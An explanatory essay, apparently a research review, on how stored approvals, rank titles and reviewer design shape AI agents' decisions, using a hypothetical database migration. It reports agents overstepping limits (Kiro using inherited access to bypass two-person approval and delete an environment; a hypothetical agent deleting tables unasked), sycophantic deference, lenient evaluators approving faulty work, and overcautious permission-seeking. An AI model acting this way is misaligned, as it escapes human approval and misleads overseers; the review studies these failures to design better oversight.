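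Assigned values can fade as well. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that models told at the start of a 100-turn conversation to show either strong or very weak benevolence gradually returned towards neutral in both cases when they were not reminded. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a similar change in writing style, with models told to be sarcastic or cold drifting back towards their usual manner.

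The models returned to the tendencies they had from training, which is almost the reverse of what people fear about powerful rulers, that office will change their character. This would be reassuring if training had made a model careful and a bad prompt had made it reckless, but it would be a problem if a developer relied on an opening instruction such as "treat every approval with suspicion", which might stop working by the hundredth turn.

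Over long conversations, the text written by Kong and colleagues' agents also shifted on several cultural scales, but the direction differed between models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards collectivism, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualism.

### How approval could feed on itself

Approval could have a larger effect over several sessions than within one, if an agent stores it and then acts on the stored version. In the migration, this might happen as follows:

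1. The agent wants to delete a small table that nobody uses, and it asks the user first.
2. The user is busy and approves.
3. The agent saves a note that the user is happy for it to delete old tables after a migration.
4. In a later session, it reads the note and deletes a larger table without asking.

If nothing goes wrong right away, the user may thank the agent, which then saves a broader note and could make an even bolder decision next time.

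The early steps are plausible. Users approve requests without reading them, as the engineer Garg expected to do with Claude Code, and Claude Code's notes can include approaches the user has confirmed. The note is also likely to lose detail. The user approved deleting one unused table, but the note mentions only "old tables". Similarly, the handoffs in Sun and colleagues' experiment kept a topic but lost the condition attached to it.

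The evidence is weakest for the claim that stored approvals lead an agent to make bolder choices. The debate and reading tasks showed that text in the context can change actions, but none of the experiments described here stored a series of approvals and then measured how much risk the agent took.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, illustrates how the loop could work if an agent treated approvals as evidence. After n approvals and no refusals, the rule puts the chance of another approval at (n + 1) / (n + 2). An agent that stopped asking once this chance reached 95% would stop after 18 approvals. But a user who never reads the requests would produce the same 18 approvals, so the record shows how readily the user approves, not how safe the deletions are.

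A record of deletions that went well would be better evidence, though still weak. If each deletion has a 1% chance of causing serious damage, 18 in a row will go well 83% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will still all go well 40% of the time. The clean record is only about twice as likely with the safer procedure, so it should not make the agent much bolder. (There is no evidence that models follow either rule. The figures only show how little such a record would justify.)

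The feedback loop could also make an agent too cautious. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to disagreement, so one stored complaint might make an agent ask permission for trivial steps long afterwards.

Real incidents show that behaviour can drift over time, but rarely reveal why. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 reported failures involving AI agents and the people who used or encountered them, and found accumulated drift in 56. In 43 of those, the agent had little autonomy, and the drift most often came from what it had retained from earlier exchanges. In the other 13, the agents worked more independently. The counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they do not show how common drift is in ordinary use.

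The case closest to this feedback loop is a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away goods. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish and eventually went broke. Each concession may have made the next one easier, but the case does not show this. The customers were also asking for favours rather than approving the agent's own ideas.

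People can also supervise less closely over the same period. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months before a fatal crash. On the last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. If users of AI agents similarly relax after a run of successes, their approvals will become less informative as the agent collects more of them.

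### What memory adds and what a fresh session removes

Without saved notes, the loop would have to restart every session. Notes let an approval affect tasks the user was not thinking about when they gave it.

Even a short note can matter, as the one-paragraph user profile showed. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested models on 2,400 histories that each covered several sessions. The models that adapted most strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed legitimate changes of belief. An agent made to ignore its memory would therefore lose some correct and useful information.

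A fresh session removes the transcript, including the agent's own arguments for its plan and the reviewers' praise. If these caused the drift, the agent should return to its earlier behaviour. Geng and colleagues measured changes immediately after the exposure, so their results do not show how long an effect lasts while the text remains in the context.

Starting a new session will not remove tendencies that come from training, and it will not help much if the session loads the old notes. Someone could test whether the notes matter by running the same decision in two new sessions, one with the notes and one without. Turning memory off may not be enough to keep earlier conversations out of the second session. Wang and colleagues describe reports that ChatGPT called users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had disabled memory.

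Some effects of past approval are stored outside the context. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which permissions or decisions that users had delegated for one purpose spread to other purposes. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Clearing Kiro's context would not have prevented this, because the permission belonged to the account Kiro was using.

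## What changes when an agent is told it is in charge

If an agent making decisions judges differently after reading "you are the team leader", rank has an effect separate from those of missing objections and praise. In the clearest experiment, a senior title made a small model move less towards its partner's view. In settings closer to real work, though, agents in charge have often accepted input from their subordinates.

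### One film review, two ranks

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted a 1972 experiment on Air Force personnel. Partners of equal rank, each believing the other had a different rank, judged whether a pattern was mostly black or mostly white. They then saw each other's choices and could change their own.

In Barkett's version, two instances of a model read the same film review and rate how positive it is, from 0 to 1. Each instance then reads a description of its partner, sees both ratings and gives a final rating. A trial counts as deference if the final rating moves more than 0.01 towards the partner's first rating. The instances exchange no arguments, so only the partner's rating and rank can influence them.

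Each row of the table covers about 500 trials. The identical pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and the unequal pairs combined GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. For identical pairs, the "stronger" column refers to the first copy.

| Models | Labels | Stronger model deferred | Weaker model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Equal rank | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Identical | First copy senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
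| Unequal | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Unequal | Equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Unequal | Stronger model senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Unequal | Weaker model senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Between identical models, the title "senior expert and team leader" lowered deference by about 18 percentage points, and "junior trainee" raised it by about 15. In See and colleagues' coin experiment, by contrast, people who felt powerless gave advice about as much weight as the control group did.

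Barkett did not run identical models without labels, so the equal-rank figures have to serve as the baseline. They are probably a fair one, because the unequal pairs behaved almost identically whether they were told they were equals or told nothing about rank.

When one model was stronger than the other, giving it the senior title halved its deference, but the junior title did not change the weaker model's. Giving the senior title to the weaker model had almost no effect on either. Barkett suggests that the models have an implicit sense of their relative ability, which a title can't override. However, the prompts describe the partner's credentials without naming the model behind them, so it is unclear what that sense would be based on.

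The scoring may explain part of the pattern. If both instances start with the same rating, neither can move towards the other, and the trial counts as no deference. Two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. That alone could explain why GPT-4.1-nano's baseline was 42.5% with a copy of itself and 75.7% with GPT-3.5-turbo. The figures for identical models would then understate deference. If 30% of those trials began with equal ratings, for example, the senior instance would have moved in 34% of the trials where it could, and the junior one in 85%.

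The scoring can't explain why the senior title had no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo. An older, weaker model may just be worse at acting on a title it is given. Both models are far behind current ones, and Barkett allowed them only a few tokens per rating, which left no room for reasoning.

### The words that follow the title

In a pilot study, Barkett gave the instances different credentials and expertise without saying who was in charge. The gap in deference was 6 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.23). It rose to 35 points when the instructions named a leader and specified whose "judgment takes precedence".

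Much of the effect may therefore be ordinary instruction-following. An agent that has read that its own judgment takes precedence is doing as told when it keeps its rating. The label also makes a claim about competence, and an expert working with a trainee should give the trainee's opinion less weight. If both raters' errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the most accurate average uses:

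weight on partner's rating = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (partner's error)²)

If the expert's typical error is half the trainee's, the expert should give the trainee's rating a weight of 20%, instead of the 50% that suits equally accurate raters. The senior instance's behaviour would have been reasonable if its label had been true. The label was false because the models were identical, but the instance had no way to know that. Barkett counted how often ratings changed but did not test whether the final ratings were more accurate, so the result doesn't show that the label damaged judgment.

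In a second version of their text-comparison experiment, Choi and colleagues took the conversations between two agents playing ordinary members of the public and changed only the second agent's role name. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, the second agent's first choice matched its partner's opening choice 91.3% of the time when its role was an ordinary member of the public and 70.0% when its role was "leader". For DeepSeek R1, the figure fell from 93.8% to 81.3% on the same texts, but on another set it was 86.7% in both roles.

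A title alone can therefore make an agent less likely to follow what it has just read, though not in every case. Some of GPT-4o's drop may reflect indecision, because in titled roles it often scored both texts equally, and ties counted as mismatches.

For the migration, "you are leading this project" and "you are the senior database expert, and your judgment takes precedence over the reviewers'" would be quite different cues. The second gives the deciding agent a rule for handling objections before it has read any.

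### Leading in secret

A developer can also hide an agent's rank from the rest of the team. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 sessions, each with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had a leader everyone knew about, some had a coordinator hidden from the other four, and some had neither. In about half the sessions, the agents lived in a fictional facility whose management system made increasingly abusive demands and finally ordered them to send one member into the freezing cold. In the other half, they reviewed a software specification.

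The main measure for the facility sessions was a "dissociation index":

index = z(share of actions that are private monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Index scores are given as z, the number of standard deviations by which a session differs from the average session. When all the agents had a long set of ethical instructions, groups with a hidden coordinator averaged 0.65, groups with a visible leader −0.34 and groups without a leader −0.08. The difference between hidden and visible leadership was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Openly putting an agent in charge did not raise the index, and the difference between visible leadership and none was not significant (p = 0.26).

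"Dissociation" is a clinical term, and Fukui is a psychiatrist, but the index was higher under a hidden coordinator than under a visible leader mainly because the agents wrote more in private. The hidden coordinator used 43.7% of its actions for private monologue, compared with 21.5% for the visible leader. It was told that the members were unaware of its existence and that its statements were "not directly visible to members", so it had little reason to speak in public. Protective words were slightly rarer under a hidden coordinator, and sexual words were about as common, so neither accounts for the higher index.

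The coordinator's instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the other members also wrote more in private, 11.2% compared with 5.4% under a visible leader. Their increase accounts for roughly half of the groups' overall increase. These members received the coordinator's summaries as anonymous notices that "team policy" had changed, while the other groups with a leader got them from a named colleague. In a story about an oppressive facility, anonymous policy notices might make anyone more guarded. That would be an effect of secrecy on followers rather than of rank on the agent that holds it.

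In the code review, every group found at least one of the three planted errors, whoever was in charge. Fukui concludes that flawless work can hide distorted internal states. But the task was too easy to reveal any difference in quality, and the scoring relied on keywords that also appeared in all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted errors. Neither half of the study measured whether leaders listened to their members, so it provides little evidence about the leaders' judgment.

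Anthropic also found that rank made little difference when it had swarms of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. In one version of the instructions, one agent was the chief executive and the others had to take assignments from it. However, the games were bad in every version, so the effect of a better or worse leader might not have been noticeable.

Some models don't act like managers even when their instructions put them in charge. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to have workers read files for it. Instead, it asked a human user to approve access to the files, or described repairs without assigning anyone to make them. The paper's explanation is that training teaches models to do the work themselves. The sample had only five tasks, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that an agent in charge can keep an assistant's habits.

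### A chief executive that usually said yes

Those habits were costly in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that sold snacks and merchandise to the company's staff, who kept talking it into bad deals. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, received reports from Claudius and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

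After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently (it refused more than a hundred). Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both gave up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount may only reduce the profit.

Refusals probably explain little of the fall in discounts. Suppose Claudius used to give 100 discounts in some period and now gives 20. If Cash approved eight discounts for every one it refused, it refused only two or three. The other 77 or so disappeared because Claudius never asked for them, perhaps because it expected a refusal, had better instructions, or offered a refund instead. (Cash may have been stricter about discounts than about other requests, in which case it deserves more of the credit.)

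A high approval rate doesn't prove that Cash was too lenient, since many of the requests may have been reasonable. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive. The company had also switched to newer models, added tools and improved the instructions, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. No one ran the same shop without Cash, so Cash's effect on profits is unknown.

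In one incident, Cash readily accepted both a proposal and a correction to it. An engineer proposed a contract to lock in the price of onions for a large purchase in January. Cash called it "Brilliant!", and neither agent saw a problem. When another staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, Cash cancelled the plan and apologised. A human executive who gave advice too little weight might have gone ahead. An agent that accepts proposals too easily may at least be easy to correct, provided someone points out the mistake.

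The two agents also praised each other, even though one was the other's boss. Staff sometimes found that they had been chatting all night, with Cash announcing "eternal transcendence" and Claudius calling this the pinnacle of achievement. Firmer instructions eventually ended these conversations.

Anthropic gives two reasons for Cash's poor performance. The first is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots. The second is that training models to be helpful may lead them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the title gave Cash the authority to refuse without changing its tendency to please.

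The stakes have since grown. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, now runs whole shops and cafés where a lead agent acts as chief executive over subagents. One lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers.

### Outvoted by vague reviewers

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight recent models in senior roles, which gives a broader picture than one shop. In the task most like the migration, an agent acted as a conference chair and decided whether to accept a scientific paper. It could read the paper, four reviews and the scientists' reply. Three reviews were vague and argued against the decision the real conference had made, while the fourth was specific and argued for it.

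The chair sided with the vague majority on 48% of papers, with rates of 20% for Claude Opus 5 and 71% for GLM-5.3. Chairs would have reached some of these verdicts without the reviews, since models that saw only the paper disagreed with the real conference 31% of the time. The reviews therefore account for about 17 percentage points on average, ranging from none for Claude Opus 5 to 47 for GLM-5.3. In a smaller test with four models, chairs followed the vague side more often as its majority grew, from 28% of the time with two reviewers against one to 53% with three against one and 62% with four against one.

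One agent read everything and recommended a decision, and a second, more senior agent read the same material plus the recommendation. The senior agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. It may have reached the same conclusions independently, but a senior agent that almost never disagrees adds little protection.

These senior agents resisted some false claims. In another task, an agent acting as a judge read a lawyer's argument that misstated the case's history, contradicting the court record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error, though some models may have known the real cases from training. The agents did worse when they had to weigh the quality of opinions. In the migration, a deciding agent with access to the backup logs would probably notice a false claim that someone had tested the backups, but it might still give three vague approvals more weight than one detailed objection.

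As in Barkett's experiment, the text that came with the title made a large difference. When the instructions also listed the chair's duties, including deciding independently and not merely counting votes, the chair followed the vague majority on 28% of papers instead of 48%. But it also agreed less often with a well-argued majority that supported the real decision (91% instead of 99%). The longer instructions seem to have made the chairs more independent in general, as well as better at spotting weak reviews.

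Xie and colleagues did not include a version without the senior role, so they can't say whether rank made the chairs more or less likely to follow the majority. Other evidence suggests that agents yield to people of many ranks. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave agents the role of a senior associate in an audit firm and had people dispute their estimates without offering new evidence. The agents gave way to their superior, to colleagues of equal rank and to a reviewer from another firm, but usually not to the client's finance chief. When the challenge came with the offer of a career benefit, they yielded less and described the offer as a threat to their independence.

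The agents in Wang's experiment gave way to an equal and to an outsider, so a challenger doesn't need higher rank to move them. No subordinate challenged them. The challenger's motives seem to matter more than rank. This is a little like Tost and colleagues' finding that powerful people accept more expert advice when they expect to cooperate with the adviser.

### Too stubborn or too easily led?

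Power is supposed to make people less easily influenced by others, and in some experiments it does. Barkett's senior instance fits this pattern, while Seymour Cash and the conference chairs appear to contradict it. However, Barkett compared the same model at different ranks, whereas the shop and the conference show only how agents behaved when in charge. A title could make an agent harder to persuade but still too easy to persuade. For example, if Cash would have approved 97% of Claudius's requests as an equal, its actual rate of 89% was an improvement, though perhaps too small a one.

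The agents also faced different pressures. Barkett's senior instance saw only a number, and keeping its own rating disappointed nobody. Cash received requests on behalf of particular customers, and approving them was the obliging thing to do. Lower-ranked agents can also influence higher-ranked ones in subtler ways. According to *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, high-status agents adapted their language style to their partner's much as low-status agents did, except in GPT models.

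Making an agent harder to persuade could improve its judgment. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested overreacted to disagreement, and a senior title might reduce that. But it would reduce the influence of good objections as well as bad ones.

Suppose a title makes the deciding agent respond half as strongly to every review, so that it multiplies its odds by the square root of each likelihood ratio. The agent starts out 70% sure of its plan and has the deferential reviewers from the earlier example. If all five approve, its confidence should rise to 87% but rises only to 80%. If it hears only one review, an objection, its confidence should fall to 19% but falls only to 42%. The title therefore makes the agent much too confident after an objection, but only a little too cautious after five deferential approvals.

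This would matter most in teams with a capable lead agent and cheaper subagents, which Fukui calls a natural design. In Barkett's unequal pairs, the senior title had its largest effect in that arrangement, cutting the stronger model's deference from 76% to 37%. If current models react similarly, a developer who tells a lead agent "your judgment takes precedence" to stop it dithering could also make it ignore the one cheap reviewer that noticed the untested backups.

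## How to get real objections from subagents

One way to get objections is to appoint a reviewer as devil's advocate, to argue against the plan whatever its merits. Experiments with people suggest that an appointed critic is better than none, but worse than a colleague who really disagrees.

### Appointed critics and real ones

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared three ways for groups of middle managers to make strategic decisions. Some groups sought consensus, some used a devil's advocate, and the rest used dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues against the proposal and also for a rival one. Both kinds of appointed dissent produced better decisions than consensus did, and neither was better than the other. Members of the groups with appointed dissent questioned their own assumptions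 more but were less willing to accept the group's decision.

A companion paper, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), offers an explanation. It found that groups with appointed dissent made better recommendations than their average member had made alone, while consensus groups did not. The consensus groups apparently failed to use what their best members knew. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that more than 20 years of research had found both techniques better than approaches without conflict.

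The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-play could replace a sincere dissenter and tested this in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and communicated only by computer, so the researchers could script everything a participant read. Each group had to agree on compensation for an injured person, and every participant started with a low figure. Each then read that two others agreed with them. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high figure, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

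Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position, so the exercise may have helped them convince themselves.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group didn't know the first advocate's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the arguments he or she was making, and knew that the third believed them. All three followed the same script as the sincere dissenter during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions and more creative ones.

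It can be reasonable to give a role-player less weight. A colleague's honest opinion is itself some evidence, whereas a devil's advocate would have objected whatever they believed. But this can't explain the result for the third advocate, whose belief everyone knew was sincere. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

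The two lines of research are compatible because they made different comparisons. Schweiger and colleagues compared the decisions groups reached through appointed dissent and through consensus, while Nemeth and colleagues compared the thoughts and solutions that appointed and sincere dissent produced. The Catholic Church has used both kinds of dissent. In 1587 it introduced a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and it abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa's case, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud.

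### When a model's objection counts as sincere

We can use this distinction without settling whether models have convictions. A reviewing model's objection can count as sincere if the model reached it before seeing the deciding agent's preferred answer and without being told to object. Such an objection depends on the facts of the migration rather than on what someone wanted to hear.

The difference affects how strongly an objection indicates a flaw. An objection from the candid reviewer in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 8. A reviewer that must always object does so whether the plan is flawed or sound, so its objections have a ratio of 1. The objection's existence is then no evidence of a flaw, and only its content can be.

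If the deciding agent can check a claim, such as that nobody has restored a backup, the claim is just as useful from a critic appointed to object as from one that objects unprompted. But an objection like "the timetable looks risky" is almost useless when the reviewer would have written something similar about any plan.

### Asking for a view before showing the plan

One way to get sincere objections is to ask the reviewer how it would do the migration. It receives the user's request, the database records and the backup logs, but not the deciding agent's plan. The software saves the reviewer's answer before showing it that plan. If the reviewer would restore a backup before deleting anything and the deciding agent's plan doesn't, that difference is an objection. It remains on record even if the reviewer later approves the plan.

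*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) provides evidence for keeping reviewers apart. Ten copies of a small model answered the same difficult question and revised their answers twice, and the most common final answer became the team's answer. In the debate version, the copies read one another's answers and reasons before each revision. In the self-correction version, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third version, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of extra text. The table shows the percentage of questions each team got right.

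| Test | Model | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Maths | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Science and logic | Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Science and logic | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Science and logic | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, though the two gaps for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens each time. Self-correction still involved ten agents and a vote, so the result is evidence that several separate opinions work better than a discussion, not that one agent works better than ten.

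The large gap for Ministral in maths probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers limited maths answers to 350 tokens. When they tried the same limit on the other test, reading colleagues' answers made Ministral write so much that 82.2% of its replies contained no usable answer.

Debate also left the agents with correct answers to fewer problems than self-correction did. In maths, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the correct answer to 39.7% of problems at the start. After two revisions, this rose to 70.3% with self-correction but only 64.5% with debate. It took little contact for agents to conform. They adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time when they saw two colleagues' answers and 73.4% when they saw nine, even though the instructions warned them that their colleagues might be wrong.

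The experiment suggests that the five reviewers should write their reports without reading one another's. It doesn't measure the effect of seeing a superior's plan, because its agents read the views of equals.

Asking a reviewer for its own plan first has weaknesses. A reviewer that hasn't seen the copying script can't find a bug in it. Planning a migration from scratch may take as much work as the original planning did, and many differences between the two plans will be harmless. The request can also reveal the answer. For example, "How would you delete the old database tomorrow morning?" contains most of the plan.

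### Giving a reviewer the evidence without the history

A reviewer can check the script without seeing the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) sets out a procedure for this. A user and a model produce a piece of work in one session. The user then gives the finished work, without the conversation, to a new session with a standard request to check five things: whether the facts are right, whether the work contradicts itself, whether it would function in its intended setting, how a reader could misunderstand it, and what is missing. The user then revises the work using the findings.

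According to *Sequential subagents*, a UT Austin lecture on coding agents, an agent reviewing its own change still has its earlier choices in context, and "agreement is the easy continuation". A fresh reviewer has no earlier approval to stay consistent with, but the lecture warns that a new context doesn't make the reviewer any smarter.

In the migration, a reviewer that saw only the plan would not know about the failed backups. The lecture's version adds selected evidence, which could include the backup logs, but the deciding agent could leave them out. A developer could prevent this by always giving every reviewer access to the logs. A reviewer without the history also misses the good reasons behind the plan, so it may waste time objecting to a deadline that the user insisted on.

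A fresh reviewer can need a lot of work, as a project at Anthropic shows. An engineer had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In the project, one agent built whole applications and a separate agent tested them by clicking through the running program. The testing agent was also too lenient. In early runs, it identified real faults, reasoned that they weren't a big deal, and approved the work anyway.

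The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, the evaluator was catching specific faults, such as users being unable to drag clips along the timeline in a music program. The engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

In an early version, the builder and the evaluator also agreed before each stage on what would count as finished, in one case with 27 criteria. This resembles asking for a view first, because the evaluator commits to a standard before it sees the result. But the project had no controlled comparison. The version with an evaluator also had a planning agent and cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, so we can't attribute the better applications to the evaluator alone.

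### Using a different model

A developer can reduce the risk of shared blind spots by having another company's model do the review. In an exercise from the UT Austin course, a second model challenges a finished change for up to three rounds.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), Yao, Shang and colleagues tested teams that ran on a single model and teams that mixed two, using the open models Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The teams answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU Pro, which tests academic knowledge, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. In one setup, two or three agents answered, read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. In the other, a judge model read the debate and had to choose one debater's answer.

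The researchers looked at debates in which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right, and counted how often the correct answer failed to prevail. Without a judge, a debate counted as a failure unless every agent ended up with the correct answer. With a judge, only a wrong verdict counted. The two failure rates are therefore not directly comparable. These are the results on MMLU Pro, in percent:

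| Team | Accuracy, no judge | Correct answer failed, no judge | Accuracy, judge | Correct answer failed, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.6 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 45.8 |
| Two Llama | 62.0 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 36.8 |
| One of each | 65.8 | 55.3 | 72.3 | 41.6 |
| Three Qwen | 72.1 | 31.7 | 72.8 | 36.4 |
| Three Llama | 65.2 | 36.6 | 66.3 | 31.3 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0 | 27.5 | 74.2 | 36.8 |
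| One Qwen, two Llama | 70.4 | 33.3 | 72.3 | 51.3 |

A single Qwen agent scored 66.5% and a single Llama agent 62.9%, so two agents without a judge were no better than one good agent.

Mixing models helped a little in some teams. Replacing one of three Qwen agents with Llama raised accuracy by about one point, even though Llama was the weaker model. But on CommonsenseQA without a judge, a Qwen-Llama pair scored 81.0%, below both the Qwen pair (83.6%) and the Llama pair (83.7%). A different model may catch different flaws, but a weaker one will also miss some that the first would have caught.

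The judge's results are a reason not to rely on one correct dissenter. Across the two sets of questions, when two debaters disagreed and one was right, the judge picked the wrong answer in 35.5% to 45.8% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A developer who has only one model might give each copy a different role, such as security expert or sceptic. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that these roles change the style of the answers but not the underlying errors, though they did not test this.

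### Telling reviewers to disagree

Yao and colleagues also varied how agreeable the agents were, using eight sets of instructions. At level 1, an agent was to put accuracy first, even if this meant disagreeing. At level 8, it was to please the other agents and agree with them, even if this made it less accurate. The researchers called the two extremes "troublemaker" and "peacemaker". They tested every combination of the eight levels and a setting with no such instruction, which made 81 for a pair of different models.

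Teams made up entirely of highly agreeable agents generally did worst. The best teams often combined troublemakers with peacemakers, perhaps because an agent that never gives way can't adopt a correct answer from another agent. On CommonsenseQA, however, the pair of one Qwen and one Llama did best when both were troublemakers.

The differences were modest. The largest gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points, for a mixed pair on MMLU Pro. On CommonsenseQA, most of the effect came from agreeable agents lowering accuracy. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on their instructions, compared with 83.6% without any. The mixed pair scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without instructions. With so many combinations, the best one would probably beat the uninstructed team slightly by luck alone.

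Changing the judge's agreeableness hardly affected accuracy. One likely reason is that a judge can't please both debaters when they disagree, so an instruction to please them gives it no reason to prefer either answer. If so, the result is weak evidence that agreeableness is harmless in a deciding agent whose reviewers all approve, since that agent can please them all by going ahead.

Longer debates made agents more sycophantic. Agents were most willing to defend their answers in the first round, so Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three. GPT-5-mini also tended to give high sycophancy scores to agents that gave up correct answers (a correlation of 0.90). Part of that correlation comes from the scoring method, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others.

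Even the level 1 instruction only asked agents to be accurate and permitted them to disagree, without requiring it, so we can learn little from these results about a true devil's advocate. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that forced dissent would lead agents to attack valid reasoning and discard correct answers, but this too is speculation. Their suspicion fits Becker and colleagues' finding that agents often made a good answer worse by continuing to criticise it.

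The wording of the request probably affects whether the objections are real. A reviewer that must list three problems with a sound plan will have to invent some. It can answer honestly whether or not the plan is sound if the request is instead to report any problem that could lose data, and to say plainly if it found none. An appointed critic is still useful, because if a capable reviewer tries hard to break the plan and finds only trivial problems, that is some evidence that the plan is sound.

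### Rewarding reviewers for the flaws they find

A developer could also reward reviewers during training for each flaw they find. None of the experiments described here used such a reward, but a simple calculation shows what it would encourage.

Suppose a reviewer gains r points for each real flaw and loses c points for each false alarm. If it thinks a possible flaw has a probability p of being real, reporting it pays when:

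p × r > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (r + c)

If a subagent is rewarded for finding real flaws and not penalized for false alarms, its best strategy is to report every conceivable problem. When the penalty for a false alarm equals the reward, it does best to report only flaws that are more likely real than not. That threshold is too high for deleting customer records, where the subagent should mention even a 10% chance of disaster. A penalty one ninth the size of the reward would set the threshold at 10%.

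Somebody also has to decide which flaws are real. If the deciding agent does this, training will favour objections that it readily accepts, and the reviewer will learn to defer to it while appearing to object. It would be better to reward the reviewer only when it demonstrates the failure with a test, for example by restoring a backup and showing that records are missing. This would discourage invented objections, but also valid ones that no quick test can confirm, such as the concern that the old database should be kept for longer than a week.

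The UT Austin lecture recommends a milder version of this that needs no training. Each report lists its evidence, the commands the agent ran and any open questions, and the receiving agent can reject a report that lacks evidence.

### A thousand agents and one strict grader

The largest team described so far had no assigned critics. According to Martin, Anthropic's 1,000 agents consisted of one lead and 999 helpers. Anthropic instructed the lead to divide the work, and the helpers to expect tasks from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. It gave the team no other structure, and the agents finished the proof in 28.7 hours.

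Deference could do little damage to the proof itself. The agents wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. If a helper had deferred to the lead instead of questioning a mistake, the invalid proof would still have failed.

Lean checks proofs but not how the work is divided, so a helper's doubts about the division would still have been useful. The software automatically sent the lead 19 messages, each with the time remaining and encouragement to keep going.

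Programs can check parts of the migration in a similar way. One can compare the number of records in the two databases, and another can restore a backup every night. This leaves the reviewers free for questions that need judgment.

### What an extra critic costs

Dissent in human groups takes time as well as goodwill. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, a study of 25 groups by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. The managers in the study by Schweiger and colleagues made faster and better decisions as they gained experience with the methods.

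For agents, the UT Austin lecture proposes a rule for when a review is worthwhile: the chance that the reviewer finds something new, multiplied by the cost of missing it, should exceed the cost of the review. The rule leaves out false alarms, which are easy to add:

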